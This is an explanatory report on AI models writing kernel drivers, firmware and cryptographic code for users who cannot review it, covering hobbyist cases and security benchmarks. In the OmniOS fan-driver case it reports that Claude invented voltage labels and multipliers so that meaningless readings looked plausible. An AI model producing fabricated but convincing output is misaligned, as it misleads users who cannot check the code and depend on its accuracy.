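# Low-level code written by AI for users who cannot review it

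## What is low-level code, and why do its faults stay hidden from the user?

Low-level code is software that runs close to a computer's hardware, or that other software has to rely on. Examples include kernel drivers, firmware and cryptographic code. Writing it used to take training that few programmers have. An AI model will now write it for anyone who asks, including a non-expert user, meaning someone who directs the model but cannot tell from reading the code whether it is correct or safe to run. The model often works as a coding agent, which writes, runs and revises the code over many steps with little human input.

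The kernel is the core of an operating system such as Windows or Linux. It controls memory, devices and all other programs. When a phone plays music while its owner reads the news, the kernel divides the processor and memory between the two apps. A driver lets the operating system control a device, and often runs with the kernel's full privileges. A webcam's driver turns a general command to start recording into the signals that camera needs.

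Firmware is software stored in a device to start or run its hardware. The program that starts a laptop before Windows loads, which many people still call the BIOS, is firmware, and so is the program inside a washing machine. NIST's *firmware*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, gives several definitions. The strictest covers only programs that nothing can alter while they run, while a looser one covers anything stored in a device's flash memory, which other software can sometimes rewrite. Finally, cryptographic code scrambles or signs data so that only the holder of a key can read it or vouch for it. A browser runs it whenever it connects to a bank.

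### How it differs from a web page or an app

The clearest difference between low-level code and ordinary applications is privilege. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that Windows applications run in user mode, each with a private range of memory addresses, so one application cannot alter another's data and a crash ends only the application that crashed. Code in kernel mode shares a single range, so a driver that writes to the wrong address may damage data belonging to the operating system or another driver. If a kernel-mode driver crashes, the whole system crashes. Some drivers can run in user mode, but many run in kernel mode, and Microsoft's *Creating Reliable Kernel-Mode Drivers* treats these as in effect components of the operating system.

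In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike shipped an update to its driver that contained a bug. Because the driver ran in kernel mode, Windows itself stopped, according to TechTarget, and heise online's *Microsoft wants to make Windows drivers more secure* reports that millions of systems failed. That failure was obvious, but a stray write into another driver's data may cause trouble only much later, in some other part of the system.

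Low-level code also differs in how it handles memory. Programmers write most kernels and much firmware in C, where the code itself must request each block of memory and give it back after use. The languages behind most web pages do this automatically. Russell's *Unreliable Guide To Hacking The Linux Kernel* explains that the usual kind of request may put the running task to sleep until memory comes free, and that kernel code may sleep only in certain circumstances. An alternative request never sleeps but is less reliable. Programmers who break the rules about sleeping "will eventually lock up" the machine, Russell warns, but the code may run well until then. Kernel code also has only about 14 kilobytes of working space on most 64-bit machines, and it must avoid ordinary arithmetic with fractions, which can disturb the calculations of an unrelated program.

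An app mostly runs in the order in which its programmer wrote it, but timers, network cards and keyboards can interrupt the kernel at any moment. When one does, a processor stops its current work to handle the interrupt, while the other processors carry on independently. A driver has to work correctly for every order in which these events can happen, and trying it out at a desk tests only a few of those orders.

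Drivers and firmware also control hardware directly through registers, small storage cells in a device that switch its functions on and off or report its state. A register looks like an ordinary memory address to the programmer but doesn't behave like one. Wilcox and Cox (2001) warn in *Bus-Independent Device Accesses* that on PCI, a common connection between processor and device, a write may still be on its way when the program moves on. Where this matters, the driver has to read something back from the same device to be sure the write has arrived. Wilcox and Cox say that many driver authors "are burned" by this and that Linux cannot hide the problem from them.

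Corrections are also slow to arrive. The owner of a web page can correct it once for every later visitor, but firmware has to be updated on each device. According to TechTerms' *Firmware*, some smart-home devices take updates through an app, but the owner of a game controller may have to download a program, connect the controller to a computer and run the update by hand, and an interruption partway can leave the device unusable. *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (Sriram, Pradhan and Saha, 2026) adds that firmware often has little memory and fewer practical protections than a general-purpose computer, so a memory fault can lead to lasting compromise of the device or costly updates in the field.

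### Faults that give no sign

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can use to break a security property, such as the secrecy of data. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists types of software and hardware weakness, each with a number and a description.

MITRE's *CWE-416* describes programs that use memory after releasing it. In one of its examples, a program encounters an error, releases a block of memory, and later tries to copy the block's contents into an error log. By then the block may hold something else. The program may crash, but it may instead leak sensitive information when it reads the block, or corrupt another part's valid data when it writes to it. The faulty code in the example also runs only after an error, so a user who tries the program when nothing goes wrong never reaches it.

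Programmers have tools for finding such faults. Static analysis inspects code automatically without running it, typically by searching for dangerous patterns. Fuzzing runs code on very many generated inputs to provoke failures. MITRE rates both as highly effective against this weakness, though static analysis finds only some instances of it. Other tools add checks to the running program, but they report only the error condition, so somebody has to trace that back to the original mistake. MITRE's ratings are for software in general, and applying them equally to drivers and firmware is an inference.

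A race arises when two threads (streams of instructions that run at once) touch the same data. Russell's *Unreliable Guide To Locking* gives the example of two threads that each have to add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. One thread reads 5, and before it writes its result, the other thread also reads 5. Both add 1 and write 6, so the counter ends at 6 instead of 7.

Nothing crashes at that point. But kernel code uses counters of this kind to record how many parts of the system still need an object, and whichever part brings the count to zero releases the memory. If the count is one too low, the memory is released too early, and some part of the kernel keeps using it. MITRE lists a real case of this, in which insufficient locking in an operating system kernel led to use after release.

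The remedy is a lock, which admits one thread at a time, but choosing the right lock takes specific knowledge. Russell's table lists the minimum protection for every pairing of ten situations in which kernel code can run. When the kernel is built for a single processor and doesn't switch between tasks midway, Linux leaves out the simplest type of lock, because no other task can run at the same time. A driver missing such a lock could therefore work correctly on that kernel but lose data on another.

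Ubuntu 17.10, a version of Linux that Canonical released in 2017, shows what a wrongly set register can do. Its driver for the flash chip that holds a laptop's firmware sent the chip one byte too many. *anyone know what happened here?* (Stojsavljevic, 2017) quotes the explanation that Nico Huber and Matt DeVillier gave on the mailing list of coreboot, a firmware project. The extra byte went into the chip's second status register and, on some chips, switched on write protection. As DeVillier remembered it, the driver was meant to lock the chip responsibly but instead swapped the protected and writable regions.

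Launchpad's *corrupted BIOS due to Intel SPI bug in kernel*, Ubuntu's public record of the fault, lists more than thirty affected models from seven makers. Their owners could no longer save firmware settings or start the machine from a USB stick. CNX Software's *Ubuntu 17.10 May Corrupt the BIOS on Some Lenovo, Acer, Dell* (2017) pointed out that many people may not have noticed, because the installed system still started normally. Meng (2017) had already posted a correction in *spi-nor* on 1 September, more than three months before Canonical withdrew the download in December. The correction changed two lines, one of them only by reducing a count by 1.

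Canonical's remedy was to leave the driver out, since hardly anybody used it. Laptops that already had the fault needed a separate repair, which only worked if the machine could still start. The owner of one Fujitsu tablet couldn't use the repair because the tablet no longer started.

Another register fault from the same year is perhaps more worrying for anyone who hopes to find every fault by reading code. On at least one Lenovo laptop, Linux flipped a single write-protection bit, and at the next start the firmware reset all its settings to their defaults. The developer Mika Westerberg, quoted by Jones (2017) in *mfd*, could say only that it did so "for unknown reasons". The driver's code contained no clue to the reset, because the laptop's firmware caused it.

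People wrote the code in all these cases. AI-written drivers are probably open to the same classes of fault, given the same language and hardware, but that is also an inference, and none of these cases measures it.

Faults in encryption can be even harder to notice. Suppose an AI model writes a program to encrypt a diary and puts the key inside the program. The encrypted file looks like random data, and the program decrypts it correctly, so it passes any functional test, which checks that code gives the expected result on chosen inputs. But anyone with a copy of the program also has the key. Finding this fault takes a security test, which checks that code resists a chosen hostile input or, in this case, a person looking for the key. Subtler faults include reusing a number that should be used only once, or a running time that varies with the secret. The diary's owner sees nothing go wrong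 in any of these cases, because the harm is that someone else can read the diary.

### What an expert reviewer contributes

An expert reviewer contributes three separate things: knowing what to require of the code, checking whether it meets those requirements, and recognising failures once the code is in use.

Before reading code for faults, a reviewer has to know what to require of it. A driver expert will want a lock on every shared counter and a read after certain writes, and a cryptographer will want the key kept separate from the program. Non-expert users are the authority on what they want, such as a printer that prints or a diary that stays private, but they usually can't translate these wishes into requirements for the code. They therefore leave the requirements out of their instructions to the AI model and don't think to check whether it meets them anyway.

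Seeing whether the code does what it should is the ability that non-expert users lack by definition.

Anyone can see a blank screen, but it is harder to identify what caused it. Nico (2017), a Toshiba laptop owner, noticed that the firmware settings had locked but blamed a failing battery rather than Ubuntu until reports of the bug appeared (*Ubuntu 17.10 corrupting BIOS*). Even experts struggle with this. Linux Pro Magazine's *Security Lessons Ftrace* describes how, in 2008, a tracing tool in the Linux kernel wrote random data over the firmware of Intel network cards, which the cards' driver had left open to writing, and ruined some of the hardware. One commenter on Launchpad was glad that the tracing tool was the cause, because it triggered the damage consistently; with a rarer trigger, the failure would have been "extremely hard to ever reproduce". A non-expert with one ruined card would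 probably have bought another without learning the cause.

Within the Linux project, part of this burden falls on maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter the project. Corbet (2025) reports in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that in August 2025 maintainers were debating what to ask of contributors who use AI models. Steve Rostedt suggested documenting that a contributor's sign-off means that they understand the code and can fix problems with it. Al Viro held that somebody must be able to answer active questioning about any change, whatever its origin. David Hildenbrand worried that contributors would just pass his questions on to the AI model that wrote the code. But someone who makes a driver for their own computer doesn't have to send it to a maintainer, and if they don't, nobody asks them these questions.

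Expertise in one of these fields does not carry over well to the others. Russell wrote the kernel guide as a primer for experienced C programmers, who still needed to learn when kernel code may sleep. A kernel developer, in turn, may be unable to judge an encryption routine. So a professional web developer who asks a coding agent for a network driver is a non-expert user for that driver.

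## Who is already using AI to write drivers they cannot review?

Several people have publicly described having an AI model write kernel code that they could judge only in part or not at all. Most wanted a device or a disk to work with an operating system that did not support it. They range from someone who doesn't program to experienced developers.

### People who wanted one thing to work

On the FreeBSD Forums, a user called ZioMario wanted a virtual machine to use his Nvidia graphics card. FreeBSD is a free operating system similar to Linux, and a virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. A virtual machine normally has only simulated devices, but passthrough gives it direct control of a real one. In his thread, *Enabled the nVidia GPU passthrough inside a Linux virtual machine*, ZioMario reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written everything, including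 changes to FreeBSD's kernel. Claude had taken much of the passthrough logic from a programmer called Corvin, whose work ZioMario trusted. When somebody asked who was going to review the code, ZioMario answered, "I think no one."

He later wrote, "I am not a C kernel programmer." He had set the goals, rejected versions that didn't do what he wanted, and tested the result on his own computer, where passthrough worked repeatedly and after restarts. He said he could answer for what the code was supposed to do but not for how the C did it, and couldn't fix a bug in the C on his own. He accepted that his tests showed only that the code worked in the conditions he had tried.

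Such tests would probably miss a failure to confine the graphics card to its virtual machine's memory. A graphics card can read and write a computer's memory directly, so with passthrough the system has to impose that restriction. Without it, the picture on the screen could look the same. ZioMario did not report testing the restriction. His code may well confine the card correctly, but he couldn't find that out by using it.

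Some objections in the thread were legal, since Claude might have drawn on Linux code, whose licence bars it from FreeBSD's kernel. The others mostly concerned reviewers' time. One critic argued that anyone, including experts, can now generate as much code as they like, but too few people can review it carefully and take responsibility for it. A reviewer can question a human author and come to trust them. ZioMario suggested that reviewers could question Claude instead, which is close to what Hildenbrand had feared in the Linux debate. The critic dismissed the idea as marketing and quoted FreeBSD's guidance, which tells contributors not to submit AI-generated changes "without substantial human review and validation".

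ZioMario and his critic agreed that an expert should read the code. ZioMario thought it deserved to be read on its merits, while the critic thought ZioMario should find a collaborator with the right skills before submitting anything. ZioMario accepted the advice but said it made no real difference to him if he found nobody, because the code worked and he enjoyed what it let him do. By the end, he called objections to the code unreasonable because he had validated it on his hardware, a stronger claim than he had made earlier. He also disclosed that Claude helped him write his replies, though he said he posted only what he agreed with, so it is hard to know how much of his earlier caution was his own.

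In autumn 2026 a newcomer to FreeBSD used ChatGPT to get the network port working on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. A driver existed, but the developer building drivers for this computer had warned in the thread where the newcomer posted, *Raspberry pi 5 status*, that the software was barely better than a prototype. The port's hardware counted incoming data, but none of it reached the operating system. After many hours of trial and error, the newcomer had two changes that fixed this. One scheduled a routine that was already in the driver but never ran.

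The newcomer then posted instructions for others, which ChatGPT had also written. They include a sensible warning that the second change lets the driver accept a generic hardware name, so anyone with different hardware should first check certain details of the device. Readers who don't understand drivers can follow the instructions but probably can't do that check.

### Some knowledge, but not of the kernel

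In *I vibe coded a driver to monitor and control the temperatures* (March 2026), the hobbyist calamityjanitor described a driver that Claude wrote for a home server running OmniOS, a free operating system built on another called illumos. Vibe coding, a term from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, means telling an AI model what one wants and paying little attention to the code. The hobbyist had experience with hardware but knew nothing about writing illumos drivers. The driver controlled the fans and reported temperatures correctly, but the voltages it reported were wrong.

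A monitoring chip reports each voltage as a plain number, and every maker of circuit boards connects the chip's inputs differently, so nobody can interpret the numbers without knowing how the board is wired. Claude didn't know, so it made up a label for each input, such as 5 volts or 12 volts, and then a multiplier that brought the reading close to the label. The results looked plausible for a long time, until the hobbyist read the code and found that the readings were meaningless.

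The hobbyist caught other mistakes in the same way. Claude's code looked for six fans where the chip supported five, and it miscalculated their speed. These faults were all on the hardware side, which the hobbyist understood. The hobbyist suspected that the illumos side had just as many, but did not know enough about it to notice them. The hobbyist also became less careful over time, reading the first version closely to make sure it would not crash the machine at once, but pasting in new versions unread by the third. calamityjanitor would not let an AI model run code in the kernel by itself, and would not want this driver in the official illumos source.

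People can also end up relying on an AI-written driver that somebody else made. In February 2026, Kupper (2026), in *[Bug 282805] Support for Aquantia AQC113 and AQC113C Ethernet Controllers* pointed out on FreeBSD's bug tracker that a new network driver was AI-generated. Kupper asked what the project's policy was and asked for a review by someone with network driver experience. In the discussion of the fan driver, a commenter defended what appears to be the same network driver as the work of an experienced engineer who had adapted a working Linux driver and followed a test plan. calamityjanitor replied that its author also called it vibe coding. People evidently use that label for code that has had very different amounts of checking, so someone about to install a driver can't tell from the label how much it was checked.

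Vladimir Varankin, a software developer, took a more systematic approach to getting Wi-Fi working on a 2016 MacBook Pro running FreeBSD. According to sk's *How AI Helped One Developer Build a MacBook WiFi Driver for FreeBSD*, he first asked Claude to adapt the existing Linux driver, but the result kept crashing the system. He then had one coding agent write an eleven-chapter description of how the Wi-Fi chip works, and had other models check it against the Linux source. A fresh agent wrote a new driver from that description. This agent tested each version in a virtual machine, which could crash and restart in seconds without harming his own computer, and kept a record of its main decisions. Varankin wrote none of the code himself. The driver connected to ordinary password-protected networks but had some stability problems.

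Varankin (2026) announced the project to FreeBSD's developers in *Rebuilding brcmfmac Wi-Fi driver with the help of AI*. He thought AI models could greatly speed up building, testing and reviewing complex code, but he didn't think they could yet produce something reliable in one go, and he was not proposing the driver for FreeBSD. By late March the agents had also connected a Raspberry Pi 4 to his home network, but he called the code "a mess" and had a list of faults to fix before the agents reviewed it in depth. Quoting this update in a reply on the same mailing list, adrian (2026) called the project "pretty neat" and encouraged him to clean it up.

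Varankin had also hoped that using Zig, a newer programming language than C, would help him follow what the agents wrote, because he was more comfortable with its guarantees than with those of C. Less than 5% of the first driver ended up in Zig. Connecting even that much to the kernel took more work than he had expected, and he later dropped Zig.

### The file system that OpenBSD refused

Thomas de Grivel wrote in *Started working on OpenBSD ext4fs implementation* (2025) that he was "completely new to Kernel side development". He was starting a driver for ext4, a file system (a scheme for arranging files on a disk) that many Linux machines use but that OpenBSD, a relative of FreeBSD, did not fully support. By October 2025 his code could open a test disk, but the kernel kept crashing, and he asked for help in *OpenBSD ext4fs update* (2025). According to his later additions to that post, the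 driver wrote about 500 kilobytes per second to a USB stick on 11 March 2026. Two days later it reached 256 megabytes per second on a fast internal drive, although that figure measured writes to temporary memory.

He described the driver as "pure AI", written by ChatGPT and Claude Code, and said he had reviewed and tested it carefully. He also wrote that he lacked knowledge of OpenBSD's internals, which must have limited what his review could catch. The driver passed a standard check that a disk's structure is consistent. But a disk can pass that check with the wrong contents in a file, and a user might discover this only on opening the file months later. The version he submitted had no journaling, a log of pending changes that helps a disk recover after a power cut.

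Corbet (2026), in LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 2, 2026*, reports that de Grivel offered this version to OpenBSD on 17 March and that the project refused it, mainly because of copyright. OpenBSD can distribute code only with the copyright holder's permission, and Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's leader, argued that the law does not yet recognise anyone who could give that permission for an AI model's output. He put the chance of accepting the code at zero. Other developers worried that the code derived from Linux's version, whose licence OpenBSD avoids. De Grivel responded that he would remove everything the AI had written. Corbet also asked who would maintain code that its nominal author does not understand, but that was not why OpenBSD refused the driver, so the refusal is little evidence of whether it was safe.

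De Grivel insisted that no Linux source had gone into the driver. He recalled that the AI tried to consult the source perhaps five times and that he stopped it each time. A reviewer with only the finished code could hardly confirm this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) argues more generally that a coding agent's actions need checking separately from its code, because the effects of those actions may never appear in the code.

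### What experts do with the same tools

Sasha Levin, a Linux kernel developer, put his name to a patch in Linux 6.15 that an AI model had written in full, including the description. Levin had reviewed and tested the patch. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) describes a talk he gave about it in June 2025.

The patch moved some code to a different set of functions for storing and looking up data. The old code gave the size of a table as 128, but the new functions needed it as an exponent of 2, so the model changed 128 to 7. It also removed a step that the new functions made unnecessary. A mistake in either change could have been easy to overlook, but Levin knew what the code should look like and could check it. When an audience member asked whether people might trust the models too much, he agreed that models can be wrong and added that people often are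 too.

By March 2026 the OmniOS driver and Varankin's were both running, so Levin's belief that models did well at small, clearly defined tasks but could not write a new device driver no longer held. Each drew on an existing Linux driver, so they were partly translations, and neither author considered the result fit for an official release. Developers have since used AI for hardware with no documentation. In October 2026 Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Red Hat Engineering Director Uses AI to Tackle Linux’s Undocumented Driver Problem*, reported that Christian Schaller, a long-time Linux developer, had turned to Claude for a driver for his photographic negative scanner. Vaughan-Nichols judged that Claude had made such hardware much easier to deal with. In the same month Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, credited Claude Code in a series of eight patches, which Rudra (2026), in *Linus Torvalds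 Says He Likes Using AI*, describes as reducing the kernel's work when many threads read the same file. Levin's doubt about reliability remains, since none of these examples measures it.

Experts also rely on AI outside their own specialism. Levin described how the team that catalogues Linux's vulnerabilities had models rewrite its scripts in Rust, a language the team was not proficient in. He found the new scripts faster and easier to maintain. These support tools run outside the kernel, so a fault in them would usually do less harm than one in a driver.

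### How common is this?

None of these sources counts the drivers that people have made with AI and cannot review, and such a count would be difficult to produce. A driver that stays on its author's computer leaves no public record. De Grivel's submission to OpenBSD did not mention AI, and one reader of Corbet's 2025 article was baffled that Levin had not disclosed the model's part in his patch. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, October 2026) reported that Linux had stopped requiring contributors to label AI-assisted code. Where maintainers refuse most AI-written patches, as gregkh does for one collection of Linux drivers, contributors have a reason not to disclose that they used AI.

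The public cases are probably not typical. People tend to write about a driver once it works, and those whose drivers have hidden faults don't know they have anything to report. The people who described these cases were also unusually frank about what they didn't understand. Every case involves a driver or other kernel code, so any conclusion drawn from them about firmware or cryptographic code is an inference.

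### How people check code they did not write

Researchers have studied how larger groups check AI-written code and how much they trust it. Most of these studies concern ordinary applications, so applying their findings to drivers is again an inference.

The best-known experiment, by Perry and colleagues (2023), is now mainly of historical interest because its AI model is many generations old. According to the summary in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), 47 people with varied programming experience attempted five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Those who used the AI wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Participants who trusted the AI less and worked harder on their instructions wrote more secure code.

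A newer experiment, in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), found misplaced confidence with and without AI, so AI can't be the whole reason for it. One task used Java's standard tools for encrypted connections, and the other used OAuth, which lets one service access a user's account on another. The participants knew that the researchers would evaluate security, but nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, and most were confident that they had. On the first task, only three people working without AI and one working with it acknowledged that their code was insecure. On the second, five without AI and two with it did. Less experienced participants judged their own code less accurately, though this difference was not statistically significant. The tasks are close to cryptography, but they involved using ready-made security tools, not writing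 an encryption routine.

Non-experts seem to know that AI-written code can be faulty. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, a mix of people who don't code, novices and professional developers. All three groups recognised both strengths and limitations in the code, but their ability to evaluate and debug it depended on experience. If that is right, general warnings will not help non-experts much, because they already expect faults but lack the experience to find them.

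Firsthand accounts suggest that some people use AI-written code without checking it themselves. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 sources from outside academic journals, describes people who skipped testing, trusted the output uncritically or asked the AI to do the checking. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a non-professional who pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the AI model. Pasting errors back may eventually get a program running, but many faults in low-level code produce no error message.

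Professionals generally check more. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* found that the experienced developers it observed avoided pure vibe coding, and it cites another study in which 75% of participants said they read every line of AI-written code. People may overstate their own diligence, however. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found that developers on the code-sharing site GitHub accepted an average of 74.1% of coding agents' proposed changes without modification. They may still have read those changes, since a good change needs no editing and a reviewer can also ask the agent to make corrections.

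*From Delegation to Action Approval* summarises work by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that even developers had difficulty reviewing unfamiliar code from agents and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

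## How often is AI-written code vulnerable, and is the rate falling?

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek et al., 2026) found that 13% of the programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, worked but failed a security test. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) put the same figure at 64%. Both can be right because the two studies set very different tasks. On short exercises, newer models write vulnerable code less often than older ones. On larger pieces of real software, most of the working code from even the best models still contains the vulnerability the researchers were looking for.

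Nearly all of these studies cover ordinary applications. A few cover firmware, but no study discussed here measured kernel drivers, so applying their rates to a driver is an inference.

### How researchers arrive at a rate

Researchers usually pick tasks in which a particular mistake is easy to make, then count how often the model makes it. They rarely take a random sample of AI-written code. The 13% comes from CWEval, a set of 119 exercises whose solutions average about ten lines. Wu and colleagues built their tasks around vulnerabilities in real projects and favoured difficult ones, and even their smallest tasks replaced 155 lines on average. The model left a vulnerability in 64% of these tasks, which is not an estimate of how much of all its code is vulnerable.

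The wording of the request also affects how often the code is vulnerable. Neither group mentioned security in the prompts for its main tests, so those tests fit non-expert users, who rarely know what to ask for.

Static analysis is a quick way to find faults in code, but it can miss most of them. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier test of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which the static analysis tool CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of programs, while people who read the code found it in 74%. Results also vary between tools. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) ran three of them on C and C++ code from ten models from 2024 or earlier, and no type of weakness appeared in all three sets of results. One tool found no weaknesses in the code from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, while CodeQL found several types.

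Attacking the finished program gives stronger evidence, and both 2026 groups did this. But an attack finds only the fault it targets, so a program that survives may have others. Wu and colleagues found that some existing security tests searched the source code for certain words instead of attacking the program, so a program could pass by containing the right comment. They had security experts rewrite the tests.

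Code that doesn't work also makes vulnerability rates harder to interpret, because a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities. When Shahid and colleagues told Llama 2 that it was good at writing secure code, CodeQL found 2 types of weakness in its output instead of 11, but Llama 2 also produced code for only 62 of the 84 prompts, down from 83.

The measured rate of vulnerable code can nearly double depending on which programs are counted. In the experiment by Sriram and colleagues, CodeQL flagged code from the model CodeLlama for 48.5% of 5,000 C tasks. But nearly 46% of CodeLlama's programs did not compile, meaning they could not be turned into something a computer can run, and CodeQL could not inspect them. It flagged about 89% of the programs that did compile.

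### Rewriting code that people got wrong

Wu's team, from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Alibaba, assembled 150 vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 came from public records, and security experts recreated the other 35 from flaws in their companies' Java code. For each one, the team removed the vulnerable code from its project and had a coding agent write a replacement from a description of what the code should do. The description did not mention security or steer the agent towards the original mistake.

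The agents did this at three sizes: one or more functions, whole files, and a large part of the project (or all of a small one). There were 450 tasks in total, across seven languages. The agents could build and test their code but had no internet access and only one attempt. Hidden tests then checked whether the result worked and whether an attack on it succeeded.

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Working and secure at all three sizes |
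|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% |

The first two columns are shares of the 450 tasks, and the last is a share of the 150 vulnerabilities. About 72% of the working code from the two best models was vulnerable, compared with 82% for Kimi-K3. Switching models would have helped on some tasks, but on 252 of the 450 no model wrote code that was both working and secure. Alibaba makes Qwen3.8-Max and used it to help write the tests and descriptions, but the model ranked in the middle, so it probably gained little from this.

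Across the six models, 30.0% of the C tasks ended in working and secure code, the highest rate of the seven languages and just ahead of Python. The rate for C++ was 19.4%, but that is based on only six vulnerabilities. C did well because nearly all its vulnerabilities concerned memory, and the models handled memory faults better than any other kind, with a rate of 34.3%. That rate counts programs that didn't work as failures. Of the memory-related programs that did work, 44% were secure.

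The figures for individual weaknesses are based on very few cases. The models avoided using memory after its release in 61% of attempts, but this figure covers only three vulnerabilities. They avoided integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage space, in 25% of attempts, based on four vulnerabilities.

Wu and colleagues think the models do better on memory safety because the safeguard belongs in the code they are writing. In one task, the code had to follow a list of references inside an image file, and an attacker could supply a file in which the list was empty. Five of the six models wrote code that handled this. Qwen3.8-Max's working notes did not mention the danger, but its code was still safe because a carefully written loop handles an empty list anyway. The models wrote code that withheld sensitive data in only 0.7% of attempts. The task description did not specify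 which data was sensitive.

A driver needs both kinds of safeguard. The length of a message from a device can be checked locally, but whether a routine may sleep, which lock protects a counter, and which memory a graphics card may reach all depend on rules outside the code the model is writing. If Wu and colleagues are right, AI models will probably do worse on this second kind than the C figure suggests. This is an inference, because the benchmark has no separate results for drivers or firmware, and its 24 types of weakness don't include races.

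The benchmark may also make the models look worse than they are. When the experts examined failed attempts, they found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including its vulnerability. That could not happen with a driver for a device that nobody has supported before, but it could easily happen with one adapted from an existing Linux driver, as several of the hobbyists' drivers were.

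Larger tasks did not produce worse security results. GPT-5.6 Sol's code both worked and was secure in 20.0% of function-sized tasks and 30.7% of the largest tasks. The researchers suggest that filling a gap in existing code can lead a model to repeat the original mistake, while a model that designs a whole module chooses its own checks. Large programs may still be less safe than small ones, because the tests checked for the same vulnerability at every size, and the largest tasks, which replaced about 4,100 lines on average, leave far more room for other faults.

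Four of the models then repeated all 450 tasks with one added sentence asking for a secure implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 reached about 38%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely changed. On memory faults, the three models that improved reached roughly 50%. Anyone can add such a sentence without understanding the code, and it seems well worth doing. Even so, the models still failed more than half of the tasks.

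### Do newer models do better?

Wu and colleagues tested each model once, so their benchmark cannot yet show a trend. Santos de Moura and colleagues, at Ruhr University Bochum, looked for one by comparing 32 models from seven families: three successive versions of each family's main model, plus any smaller, cheaper versions available. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of the 119 CWEval exercises, for a total of 380,800.

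Their main measure is the share of programs that work minus the share that both work and pass the security test. If 90% work and 70% also pass, the difference is 20 percentage points, and a user who accepts the first working program has about a 22% chance (20 out of 90) of accepting a vulnerable one.

For the newest main models, the gap ranged from 13 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's gap fell by more than half from about 30 points for its first version in the study. DeepSeek's narrowed by 9 points, and those of the four other Chinese families (Qwen, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax) narrowed by 4 to 6. Google's narrowed by less than 3 points, which could be chance.

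However, the gap between the rate of working code and the rate of working and secure code can hide progress. For Google's models, the first rate rose from 69% to 94% and the second from roughly 38% to 66%, so the gap hardly changed. But the vulnerable share of their working programs fell from about 44% to 30%. In all seven families, the newest main model wrote working and secure code more often than the first one did.

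Progress was uneven. OpenAI made all of its gains between the first version and the second, GPT-5, whose gap of about 10 points was slightly smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Smaller models sometimes did worse. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheaper version of Sol, had a gap about 6 points wider than Sol's. With fifty attempts at each task, the gap shrank in every family because there was a better chance that at least one attempt would be secure, but a user who can't read the code has no way to tell which one.

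Some of the setbacks involved faults that matter in low-level code, such as out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads past the end of the memory it should use. OpenAI's first models in the study never made this mistake in working code, but its newest ones did. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code vulnerable to integer overflow more often than any of the other newest models, although its predecessor almost never did. CWEval tests several weaknesses with only one or two exercises, so these results may reflect the particular exercises more than the models. They are still a reason not to assume that an update makes every kind of fault less likely.

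The study did not include Anthropic's Claude models, because Cannavale and colleagues had already tested them on the same exercises. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that the earlier study also found a significantly narrower gap for newer Claude models.

For 27 of the 32 models, working C code was vulnerable more often than working code in any of the four other main languages. This comparison leaves out the exercises most like driver code, which are in CWEval's separate group of C exercises on memory safety. That group had the lowest rate of vulnerable code in every model. C's poor result comes largely from two other weaknesses: failing to stop a user's text from running as code on a web page, and letting a user reach files outside the intended folder. Python and Go offer a ready-made function for cleaning up the user's text, but in C the model has to write its own and often doesn't.

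So C ranked best in one benchmark and worst in the other mainly because the tasks differed, and the models handled memory comparatively well in both. Santos de Moura and colleagues attribute C's web faults to models following the shortest path that the language or the prompt offers, whether or not it is secure. This may also matter for drivers, because C leaves more of the safeguards to the programmer and kernel code adds rules of its own, but neither study tested whether this makes AI-written drivers less secure.

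### What two security firms report

In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, AI models passed an average of 56% of security tasks, compared with 55% in the company's first report. Veracode sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

The average can stay almost flat even if a few leading models improve, as long as many others stay around 50%. More than half of the models scored between 50% and 53%, while the best, GPT-5.5, scored 68%. Veracode also gives averages of 51% for models that specialise in coding and 52% for general-purpose ones, but an average over both groups can't be 56%. It may have used different sets of models for these figures.

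Results for single weaknesses are easier to check against other work. Models passed only 12% of Veracode's tasks on log injection, in which an attacker adds false entries to a program's records. Santos de Moura and colleagues likewise found that nearly all working code in their log exercises was vulnerable, in every family.

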